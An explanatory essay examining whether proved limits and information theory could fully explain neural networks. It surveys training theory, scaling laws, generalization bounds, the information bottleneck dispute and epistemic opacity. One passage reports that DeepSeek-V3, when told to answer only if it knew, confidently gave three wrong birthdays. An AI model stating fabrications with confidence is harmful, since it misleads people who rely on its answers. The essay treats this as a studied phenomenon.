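# Could formal and information-theoretic limits fully explain AI systems, and would they then stop seeming like superhuman agents?

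## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned on examples, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and the strongest chess programs all rely on such networks. Their builders can read every one of these numbers but still cannot explain how a large network does most of what it does. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about what these systems can compute, what they can learn from data and how short a description of them can be. Could such results one day fully explain AI systems, and would the systems then stop seeming like superhuman agents? Some people think the mathematics will turn the networks into well-understood machinery that no longer seems like a superhuman agent. Others think the systems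 will stay opaque to people whatever anyone proves about them. They disagree partly because "fully explained" and "superhuman agent" can each mean several different things.

### Known arithmetic, learned numbers

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often a kind of threshold. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero outputs 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next, so a whole network is this one operation repeated a great many times. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, an explanation for lay readers, Gyges describes the result as a big stack of matrices, the tables of numbers that millions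 of people have seen in college mathematics.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. As Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the procedure, researchers first choose an architecture: how many neurons there are and how they connect. That choice fixes a family of possible networks, one for every setting of the weights. A loss function then scores how far a network's outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. Training begins from some initial weights, usually random, and changes them a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the loss. In symbols,

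θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η for the size of the step. The name for this is gradient descent. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the examples come from text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Deep learning systems are unusually open to inspection. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value at every step of training. Meteorologists have no comparable access to the atmosphere. They think the main obstacle is complexity, since it is hard to understand how the parts behave together even when each part is clear.

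A chess player facing a program might want to know how many moves ahead it looks, in order to set a trap that takes one move longer to spring. If a programmer wrote the search by hand, the player can find the number by reading the code. If the program is a trained network that picks its moves directly, nobody wrote such a number. The network may do something like looking ahead, do it only in certain positions, or not do it at all. The weights determine which, but a list of them wouldn't help the player. Gyges makes the same point about a language model that writes a poem on request. Every word of the poem depends on every word of the request, the earlier words of the poem, a small random factor and millions or billions of weights. Gyges grants that calling all this "just statistics" is accurate, but says it is about as informative as calling a particular river just water.

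### What a proved limit looks like

A formal bound is a proven limit on what any system of a given kind can do or learn, or on how short a description of it can be. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published one of the first in AI in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which dealt with networks that have only an input layer and an output layer. According to MIT Technology Review, they proved that such networks could perform only the most basic functions.

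The textbook example is a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. When only the first input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ is greater than t, and by the same reasoning w₂ is greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, although it should output 0. No choice of weights and threshold therefore gives the right output for all four pairs of inputs.

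More data or longer training cannot help, because the proof covers every possible setting of the weights. But it applies only to the stated kind of network. A network with a middle layer can do the task easily. One neuron detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output neuron subtracts the second from the first. Researchers of the time knew that deeper networks could in theory do far more, but they had no way to train them, and most gave up on neural networks. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that deeper networks could be trained with an algorithm called backpropagation, which works out how each weight in each layer contributes to the error.

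A theory can make predictions instead of proving bounds. Simon and colleagues use the name learning mechanics for a proposed physics-like theory of how training shapes a network. This research programme studies aggregate quantities, such as the average error, and prioritises accurate predictions of the typical case over guarantees about the worst case. In engineering, a proof that no bridge of a certain design can carry more than fifty tonnes is a bound, while a calculation of how far a particular bridge will sag under ten tonnes is closer to a mechanics. People who hope for a full explanation of AI draw on both kinds of result, but success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

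### Surprise and length of description

Information theory supplies two measures that recur in the debate. The first, log perplexity, measures in bits how improbable the true answer was according to the model. It equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If a language model gave the word that came next a probability of 1/8, its log perplexity on that word is 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. A probability of 1/2 would give 1 bit, certainty 0 bits, and a probability of one in a thousand about 10 bits. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines perplexity itself as one divided by the probability, which is 8 in the example. Many practitioners instead average over the length of the text, so two published figures may not be on the same scale.

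The total number of bits for a passage is very nearly the size of the file an engineer would get by using the model's predictions to compress it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers apply the measure to the raw model, after its first round of training on text. The measure does not depend on the later round of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs to teach the model to write code, solve science problems and behave helpfully.

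Log perplexity also has a floor that depends on the data. No predictor, human or machine, existing or future, can average less than 1 bit per toss on a fair coin. In this debate, "information-theoretic" refers to limits of this type.

The second measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times, which is two million characters long but can be produced by one line of code well under a hundred characters long. A record of two million coin tosses is very unlikely to have a program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length in bits can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. A string can seem patternless and still have a short program, as the first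 million digits of pi do.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns a given input into a given output. If the output just repeats the input, this length is tiny, however long the input is. Both this and the unconditional version ignore how long the program takes to run, and no general method can calculate either for an arbitrary string. Researchers use them in proofs, not to measure the exact complexity of something like English.

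These measures let theorists state exactly what an explanation has to achieve. A faithful explanation is a description from which the reader can recover the system's behaviour. Suzuki and Wang count it as completely faithful if some fixed rule for reading it yields the probability of every output for every input, to any precision. "It translates English into French" fails that test. A printout of all the weights, together with the code that uses them, passes, but it isn't illuminating. They therefore treat readability as a separate requirement and argue that an explanation must be short for a person to take it in. Their main theorem is that, averaged over cases, log perplexity plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot fall below the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the right answers, apart from small corrections.

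### Four meanings of "fully explained"

Specialists disagree about whether anyone understands even the networks that exist now. Simon and colleagues call the field's understanding "primitive". Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and so know their structure, their purpose and the function they were meant to approximate. They also point out, correctly, that "understanding" is not a technical term in such disputes. Both camps could be describing the same facts but applying different standards of understanding, of which there are at least four.

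Prediction is the least demanding kind of explanation. Someone can explain a system in this sense if they can tell in advance what it will do. In one way this is trivial, because a second copy of the network will produce the same output if given the same input and the same random numbers. Scientists usually want more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses networks that forecast the results of experiments, treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep understanding. A forecast may succeed because of a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the data, and tests on more data of the same kind may not tell these apart. The same is true of forecasts of the network's own behavior.

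A description of the mechanism identifies the parts inside the network and what each contributes. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find these parts, the features and circuits that produce a trained network's behaviour. Researchers have not settled what counts as a part. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work looked for single neurons that respond to recognisable visual concepts, and later work looked for directions that run across many neurons at once. Work on networks that process information over time looked for paths through the space of their possible states. When Guest and colleagues write that people already know the mechanism, they mean the structure that engineers designed, which is different from any of these.

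Why training produced this network rather than another is a separate question. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights evolved during training. Full access to the network and its training does not remove either. Their examples of training phenomena that researchers have struggled to explain include grokking, in which a network starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers can replay such a run step by step, with every weight on record, and still not know why the change came when it did.

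Finally, an explanation may have to be one a person can follow. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who cannot know or follow all the steps that matter to its result. Gyges finds that a computer can help trace the causes of a particular output, but that the resulting summary is usually either uninformative or still too much to take in at once.

We can easily have one of these without the others. A researcher might describe exactly the circuit a network uses to add two numbers but have no idea why training produced it. A formula might predict a model's average log perplexity to within a percent before training begins, but be useless for predicting a particular sentence the model will write. Software might trace every step behind one answer and print a correct account ten million lines long that nobody can follow.

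### Three parts of "superhuman agent"

"Superhuman" here means better than the best people at a stated task. Simon and colleagues use the word to describe performance when they write that trained networks reach superhuman levels on a wide array of tasks. A system can be superhuman without being perfect or having goals. A chess program that beats the world champion may still blunder, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division but has no goals. A contest can settle whether a system is superhuman at a task without any theory of how the system works inside.

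An agent pursues goals. It acts to bring about some outcome, and if something blocks one route, it tries another. A mouse looking for cheese does this, so an agent need not be superhuman. It is debatable whether an AI system has goals or people simply find it convenient to predict its behaviour as if it did, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The answer depends on how the system is organised and on what counts as having a goal, so test scores alone will not settle it.

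Awe is the feeling of standing before something greater than oneself. It depends on the observer, so it can fade when someone learns how a machine works, even though the machine hasn't changed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, began his 1966 paper about it with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. Guest and colleagues suspect that some of the mystery has a commercial use, and they describe talk of systems beyond anyone's understanding as a way to sell AI "through mystification".

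With four meanings on one side and three on the other, an argument about explanation and superhuman agents can succeed for one pairing and fail for another. Suppose someone shows a spectator, layer by layer, that a chess network only multiplies, adds and applies thresholds. The spectator may well lose the awe, but the network will still win at chess, and whether it has goals will remain an open question. Or suppose a theorem rules out any short and completely faithful explanation of a capable language model. That would disappoint a person who hopes to follow every step, but a laboratory could still predict the model's average error, and an interpretability researcher could still find the circuit behind a particular mistake.

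## The case that formal limits will make neural networks understood

People who expect mathematics to dispel the mystery of neural networks start from how openly engineers build and train them. From there, an argument for full understanding could run as follows:

1. Researchers can write down everything that goes into training a network and measure everything that happens during it.
2. The training data limit what the network can learn.
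3. The architecture limits what the network can compute.
4. Once mathematicians have proved tight limits on learning and computing, little about the network remains to explain.

A limit is tight if some real system comes close to it. Nobody will run 100 metres in two seconds, but that limit is too loose to help explain why the best sprinters take nearly ten.

No single result establishes the whole argument. Several, though, have taken something puzzling about neural networks and made it look almost obvious in hindsight.

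### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues' proposal for a learning mechanics is the fullest recent statement of the hope for a theory. They see the main obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, so they need to show that simple regularities underlie the complexity, and they offer five lines of evidence.

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If the neurons pass on their weighted sums without applying a threshold, the whole network just multiplies its input by a single matrix. Its training is still complicated, because the weights of different layers multiply one another, but in 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how it proceeds for simple data and carefully chosen starting weights. The network learns the strongest pattern linking inputs to outputs, then the next strongest, and so on. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated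 ones.

Theorists have also learned from imagining infinitely large networks, much as the gas laws treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. In an infinitely wide layer, they can follow the population of neurons rather than each neuron. Such a network can train in two ways, depending on how strongly the theorist scales down its output at the start. In "lazy" training, no weight moves much and the network keeps its initial random features, while in "rich" training it develops new features that suit the data.

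Other regularities came from experiments. When a network trains by gradient descent on its full dataset at every step, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction climbs to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. For a step size of 0.01, that is a curvature of 200. If the loss were a simple bowl, L = ½aθ², where a is the curvature, training should diverge above this value. One step takes θ to θ − ηaθ, which is (1 − ηa)θ. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last one did. Theorists explain the levelling-off by this overshooting, which pushes the weights of a real network towards flatter ground, but they can't yet give a quantitative explanation of why the curvature climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

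Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between seemingly different networks. Two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although how similar they appear depends on how researchers measure similarity.

They want a theory that is "simple, illuminating, and satisfying in its demystification of deep learning", not a theory of everything. A good theory, they argue, gives up detail for insight, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. Because they put typical-case predictions ahead of worst-case guarantees, they support only part of the argument above. They agree that researchers can see the whole process and they expect a theory to come, but they do not claim that proved limits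 will supply it. In their view, information theorists still have to work out how the architecture and the training process produce the compression that information-theoretic accounts of learning rely on.

### Predicting the best settings and the final score

The remaining evidence is that theory has saved people money in choosing the settings that engineers fix before training. The most sensitive setting is the learning rate, the step size η. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, training fails. The best value used to change with the size of the network, for reasons nobody understood, and finding it by trial and error on a very large model would mean paying for many large training runs.

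Greg Yang and colleagues split the learning rate into two factors, η = η₀ × widthᶜ, where width is the number of neurons in a layer. They then looked for exponents, for the learning rate and for the starting weights, that keep training from exploding or stalling in an infinitely wide network. Every such choice leads to either lazy or rich training. Since most tasks require a network to learn features, engineers should choose the exponents that give rich training, a recipe called the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. With the width factored out, the best η₀ should stay about the same as the network gets wider.

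Experiments support this. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, at various widths on text from Wikipedia. Under the standard setup the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, and under µP it hardly changed. An engineer can therefore tune a small model and use the same learning rate for a big one. Simon and colleagues report that developers now use µP to train language models at production scale. The theory is still incomplete because it describes infinitely wide networks, and the method only helps if the best learning rate stabilizes at widths that are practical to train. Some evidence suggests that a few summary statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width grows and largely determine the best learning rate, but the infinite-width mathematics alone doesn't guarantee this.

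The final score of a training run is also surprisingly predictable. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use a well-known form of the neural scaling law,

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Researchers estimate the other constants by fitting the formula to completed runs. With a fitted value for β of 0.37, doubling the data shrinks the last term by about 23%, and a tenfold increase shrinks it by about 57%. Laws of this kind hold over many orders of magnitude, and developers use them to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data.

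But nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, or can reliably calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. If understanding means prediction, the scaling laws are already a success, but an account of why training works would still have to explain them.

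### Why language models make things up

Hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods with confidence, is among the behaviours that formal limits explain best. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

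Hallucinations, they write, "need not be mysterious". Their proof turns a generator of statements into a judge of statements. Take a mixture that is half true statements, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half false ones, drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. Let the model judge each statement by the probability it gives it, accepting the statement if this is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

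rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to all the accepted statements together and how often such statements really occur.

The inequality holds because either kind of misjudgement makes false output more likely. If the judge accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If the judge rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability. Probabilities add up to one, so the missing probability must go to other statements. Good calibration keeps much of it from going to the accepted statements, and the rejected truths cannot take much because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Most of it therefore goes to falsehoods.

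Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the name to the date. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, no model can do better than chance at judging claims about it. Famous people's birthdays appear often in the data, but others may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from some corrections, the error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

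Facts seen only once matter, even though the model could have memorised them, because they indicate how much the data left out. If a birdwatcher has seen many of the species on a list only once, there are probably plenty more to come. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. That chance is about equal to the share of observations so far that were of things seen only once.

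For a perfectly calibrated model and fixed-format birthdays, the corrections come to 2/364 plus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. They lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to under 8% with a million examples, but only to about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above this minimum, so the limit is tight for arbitrary facts of this type, which is unusual in the theory of neural networks.

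The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a narrower version that did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that older bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. It also distinguishes two easily confused claims, that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all and that it must do so at a particular rate.

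The inequality also covers errors that come from the architecture. A trigram model, standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, even though "her mind" should follow the first and "his mind" the second. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern transformers no longer make this error, though they have other limits on what they can compute.

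Some systems would never hallucinate, such as a program that looks up a fixed list of answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem applies to base models, which have had only the first round of training on text. That training pushes them towards calibration, because if δ isn't zero, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would lower its loss. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how developers grade their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore one that doesn't answer. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident, and taking off nine points for each wrong answer. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score for answering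 is then 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for not answering.

A failure that once seemed alien now resembles a student guessing in an exam. This is a strong example for anyone who hopes that mathematics will make AI seem ordinary.

### What one more example can add

More data should help a model to fill the gaps, but by how much? Stone (2025), in *Why bigger training sets must yield diminishing returns*, offers a strikingly simple limit. Adding one item to a training set of n items cannot provide more than

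ΔH = 0.5 log₂((n + 1)/n)

bits of additional information. For n = 1,000 this is about 0.00072 bits. For n = 1,000,000 it is about 0.00000072 bits, a thousand times less. Stone concludes that diminishing returns are inevitable for any AI system, so that no special explanation is needed when progress from extra data slows down.

Under the formula, the limits for every item from the thousandth to the millionth add up to 0.5 log₂(1,000), or about 5 bits, because nearly all the terms cancel. That total makes sense for estimating a single quantity, such as the average height of a population, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Each doubling of the sample therefore adds half a bit of precision.

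It makes much less sense for facts. One birthday out of 365 equally likely dates carries about 8.5 bits, so a model can learn more from a single obituary than Stone's formula would allow for 999,000 further items. The formula is far too low as a limit on everything a language model could learn from its data. It fits the parts of learning where each example gives more evidence about the same few quantities. Language contains plenty of those, but also many separate facts, such as birthdays. The scaling laws show that language models do get diminishing returns from more data, but this formula doesn't give the rate.

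### Why a huge network doesn't just memorise

An older puzzle is why large networks work on new examples when they could memorise their training data and fail on everything else. They are flexible enough to fit even completely random labels, where there is nothing to learn.

A short rule is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. Suppose a rule matches 100 recorded coin tosses. If it takes only 10 bits to write down, it is one of at most 1,024 such rules, and the chance that any of them would match all 100 tosses by accident is less than 1 in 10²⁷. The match is then strong evidence of a real pattern. If the rule takes 100 bits, however, it might just be a list of the results.

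For errors measured between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/p))/(2m)),

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained model in bits, m is the number of independent training examples and p is the small probability that the guarantee fails. Any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on K. With ten million documents, a model that fits into a million bits incurs a penalty of about 0.19. A model with 124 million weights stored at 16 bits each incurs a penalty of about 8.3, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the guarantee is worthless.

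*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first guarantee of this kind for language models that was better than random guessing. The researchers used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, but trained it so that a much smaller set of numbers determined all the weights. They proved that this compressed model would fail to rank the right next token first at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The guarantee was weak, and the compressed model often produced ungrammatical text. The ordinary version predicted text far better but had no useful guarantee. Still, the proof showed that a language model can find patterns that hold beyond the text it has seen. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tokens, the guarantee on the top-ranked token disappeared, as expected if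 the model had been relying on real structure.

Later work made the guarantees much stronger by treating each token, instead of each document, as a data point. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof needs a different kind of probability theory, but there are vastly more tokens than documents. This let Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtain guarantees for Meta's LLaMA2 models after only rounding each weight to 2 bits. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they guaranteed that the version with 7 billion weights would miss the right next token at most 47.5% of the time, and the version with 70 billion weights at most 58.3%. The bigger model predicts better, but its guarantee is weaker because its file is so much larger. The guarantees cover only new continuations of passages already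 in the dataset, not new passages.

Finzi and colleagues addressed the problem that bigger models got worse guarantees. Developers who want the best model for their money train it on about 20 tokens per weight, so the data grow with the model. In a typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per weight, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about 2.6 bits per token. The training loss is around 2.9 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. When the researchers evaluated their bound on Pythia, a family of openly available models, it improved with size, partly because larger models' predictions vary less in quality from token to token and partly because rounding the weights of larger models does less harm.

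They also estimated how much information training puts into a model. They compared the model's loss on each new token during training with the finished model's loss on the same token. The sum of these differences over the whole run is a rough upper bound on the information in the weights. For Pythia, this sum grew only as the square root of the model's size, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would hold at most about three times as much information. This also suggests diminishing returns, though the decline is slower than Stone's formula gives for each added item.

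These results help explain how a network with billions of weights can avoid mere memorisation. Its weights hold far less information than their number suggests. But the guarantees are not tight. The real difference between a language model's loss on training text and on new text is usually tiny, far below 2.6 bits. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot explain why the complexity is so low. They measured it from the course of training, which could in principle have gone differently. The deeper question is whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

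### Setbacks

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby made an ambitious attempt to explain deep learning with information theory, though it later ran into problems. They proposed that a network learns in two phases, an idea known as the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. They tracked mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a short fitting phase, a layer's activity comes to carry more information about both the input and the right answer. In a much longer compression phase, the layer discards information it doesn't need for the answer. They argued that the randomness of gradient descent causes this compression, and that compression is why networks do well on new data.

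In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found that none of these claims holds in general. A review, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), traces the compression phase to the type of neuron. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used neurons whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, many different inputs push such a neuron to almost exactly −1 or 1. A measurement that sorts outputs into bins can then no longer distinguish them, so the measured information falls. Saxe and colleagues saw no compression with neurons that replace negative sums with zero and have no upper limit, though the networks learned just as well. Networks that had shown a compression phase still showed one when the randomness was removed from training. Saxe and colleagues did find that networks discard irrelevant information,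 but this happens while the networks are fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

The dispute turned bitter, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a reply that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply had some merit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used better estimates and found compression with other types of neuron as well. But the amount of compression varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists further studies that found two phases, but *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) still describes the results as inconsistent.

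Part of the problem is that the outputs of a network without randomness have no useful finite mutual information with a continuous input. Researchers must first round the numbers or add noise, and the answer depends on how they do it. The theory therefore rested on a quantity that researchers had no agreed way to measure. Compression survived as an explanation, but in the more modest form that Lotfi and Finzi use, where it means the size of a file.

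Sceptics also complain more broadly that theorists have had trouble connecting their work with frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. Much of the theory explains things engineers have already discovered. Sceptics say that even the learning-rate recipe can be derived from toy calculations or found by trial and error, and some report hearing from engineers that academic theory has not helped with large language models. Others conclude that the important complexity must lie in the data.

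Simon and colleagues accept that building up to large language models will be "a heavy lift", but they expect theories of small pieces, such as learning rates, to be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. They add that other sciences took decades to mature, and that many of the phenomena worth explaining appeared only in the past few years, as models grew. To those who want a theory of data, they reply that the field needs both that and a theory of how a network learns from data. These are fair reasons for patience, but weaker evidence that a theory will extend from learning rates to the chatbot behaviour that puzzles people. Simon and colleagues themselves expect mechanistic interpretability and the study of models' behaviour to do part of that work.

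### From tight limits to nothing left unexplained

Even if theorists overcame all these difficulties and made every bound as tight as the one for birthdays, the last premise of the argument would still be in doubt. In the nineteenth century, physicists proved that the maximum fraction of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. This limit is illuminating, but it is the same for a piston engine and a turbine, and an engineer who knows only the limit can't repair either.

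The hallucination bound likewise explains why a model will get some birthdays wrong, and roughly how many. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July when Kalai and colleagues asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, or why it answered at all when they had told it not to if it didn't know.

A defender of the argument can reply that these are details, not mysteries. Physicists can't follow each molecule of air in a room, but nobody thinks the air is mysterious. This reply works when the details don't matter. They almost never matter for air, because people care about its temperature and pressure, which are averages. But people often care about one particular answer from a language model, such as a diagnosis or a line of code that controls a machine, and an average over millions of answers may not help them.

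In *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, Misra (2026) distinguishes the statistics of a sequence, such as the digits of pi, from the short program that generates it. Training a language model means adjusting it to assign higher probability to the text it sees, which is a statistical task, and Misra concludes, "Deep learning learns the outputs. It does not learn the program." That is too strong as a claim about every network. One way to predict the outputs well is to compute them with the right program, and researchers have found networks trained on clock arithmetic that had learned an algorithm for it.

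But the distinction applies fully to people who study networks through limits on their errors. There are 144 ordered pairs of hours to add on a twelve-hour clock. One network might store all 144 answers, while another calculates each one. Neither makes mistakes, so no theorem about error rates could distinguish them. A researcher would have to look inside the networks to tell which is which.

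## The case that opacity remains whatever is proved

People who expect AI systems to stay opaque start from the fact that someone can inspect and understand every step of a network's computation without grasping the whole. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 carries out roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions to produce a single token. Each is school arithmetic, but a person who checked one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 440 years. A theorem about error rates doesn't reduce the number of operations, so people who hold this view don't need to dispute any of the results about training or hallucination.

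### Opaque to whom?

The idea comes from the study of computer simulations, such as weather models. Scientists write the equations, a computer works out the consequences in a huge number of small steps, and nobody can check more than a few of those steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote in a 2004 book that most steps in many simulations are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*).

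Five years later Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave two definitions. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether and why its result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. A company's payroll program is opaque in the first sense to a new employee who hasn't read it, but a week of reading may change that. A month of a supercomputer's work is essentially opaque to people, because no one could follow it however much they read.

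Both definitions make opacity relative to a knower. One mathematician may need to see a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that the limits of a whole population matter as well as those of individuals, and warns against reading too much into "essential". The word means that people have no realistic way of getting past the opacity, not that it belongs to the machine or would hold in every possible world.

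Humphreys dismissed arguments about what people could do "in principle". When his critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss imagined a future computer that calculates every state instantly, he called it a fantasy. A weather model that takes a million years to run can't predict tomorrow's rain. By the same standard, a language model is no less opaque to us because an immortal clerk could trace its arithmetic.

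Even a complete record of a system may be of little use. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and someone would still have to work out where on the tape to find turbulence or temperature. A network's weights and intermediate values are a similar record, but harder to interpret, because physicists already had the concept of temperature and nobody has a list of the concepts to look for in a network.

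But Humphreys conceded, in reply to a question from Frigg and Reiss, that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians discovered new functions that solved its equation directly. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes about a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 in one line. Anyone who thinks networks will stay opaque whatever mathematicians prove therefore has to hold that networks have no such shortcut, or none that people could use.

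### Knowing every step but not the method

During the French Revolution, large teams of human computers drew up mathematical tables. Each did one small step without needing to understand the rest, but a master mathematician could survey the whole process. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Charles Babbage modeled his calculating engine on this arrangement, which helps explain why opacity was not a central concern in early computing.

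The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) recounts that by 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had reduced the theorem to a check on 1,834 graphs, which are diagrams of points and lines. A supercomputer took more than a month to carry out the check. The proof is too long for anyone to read through, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the computer was doing. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was working on and how, because it followed the procedure they would have used by hand.

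Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a deep network to recognise graphs that need no more than four colours. It has never made a mistake in tests, and in about a minute it classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. Again nobody can follow all the steps, but now nobody knows the method either. The mathematician can look up any weight, but there are too many to survey, and none is labelled with its function.

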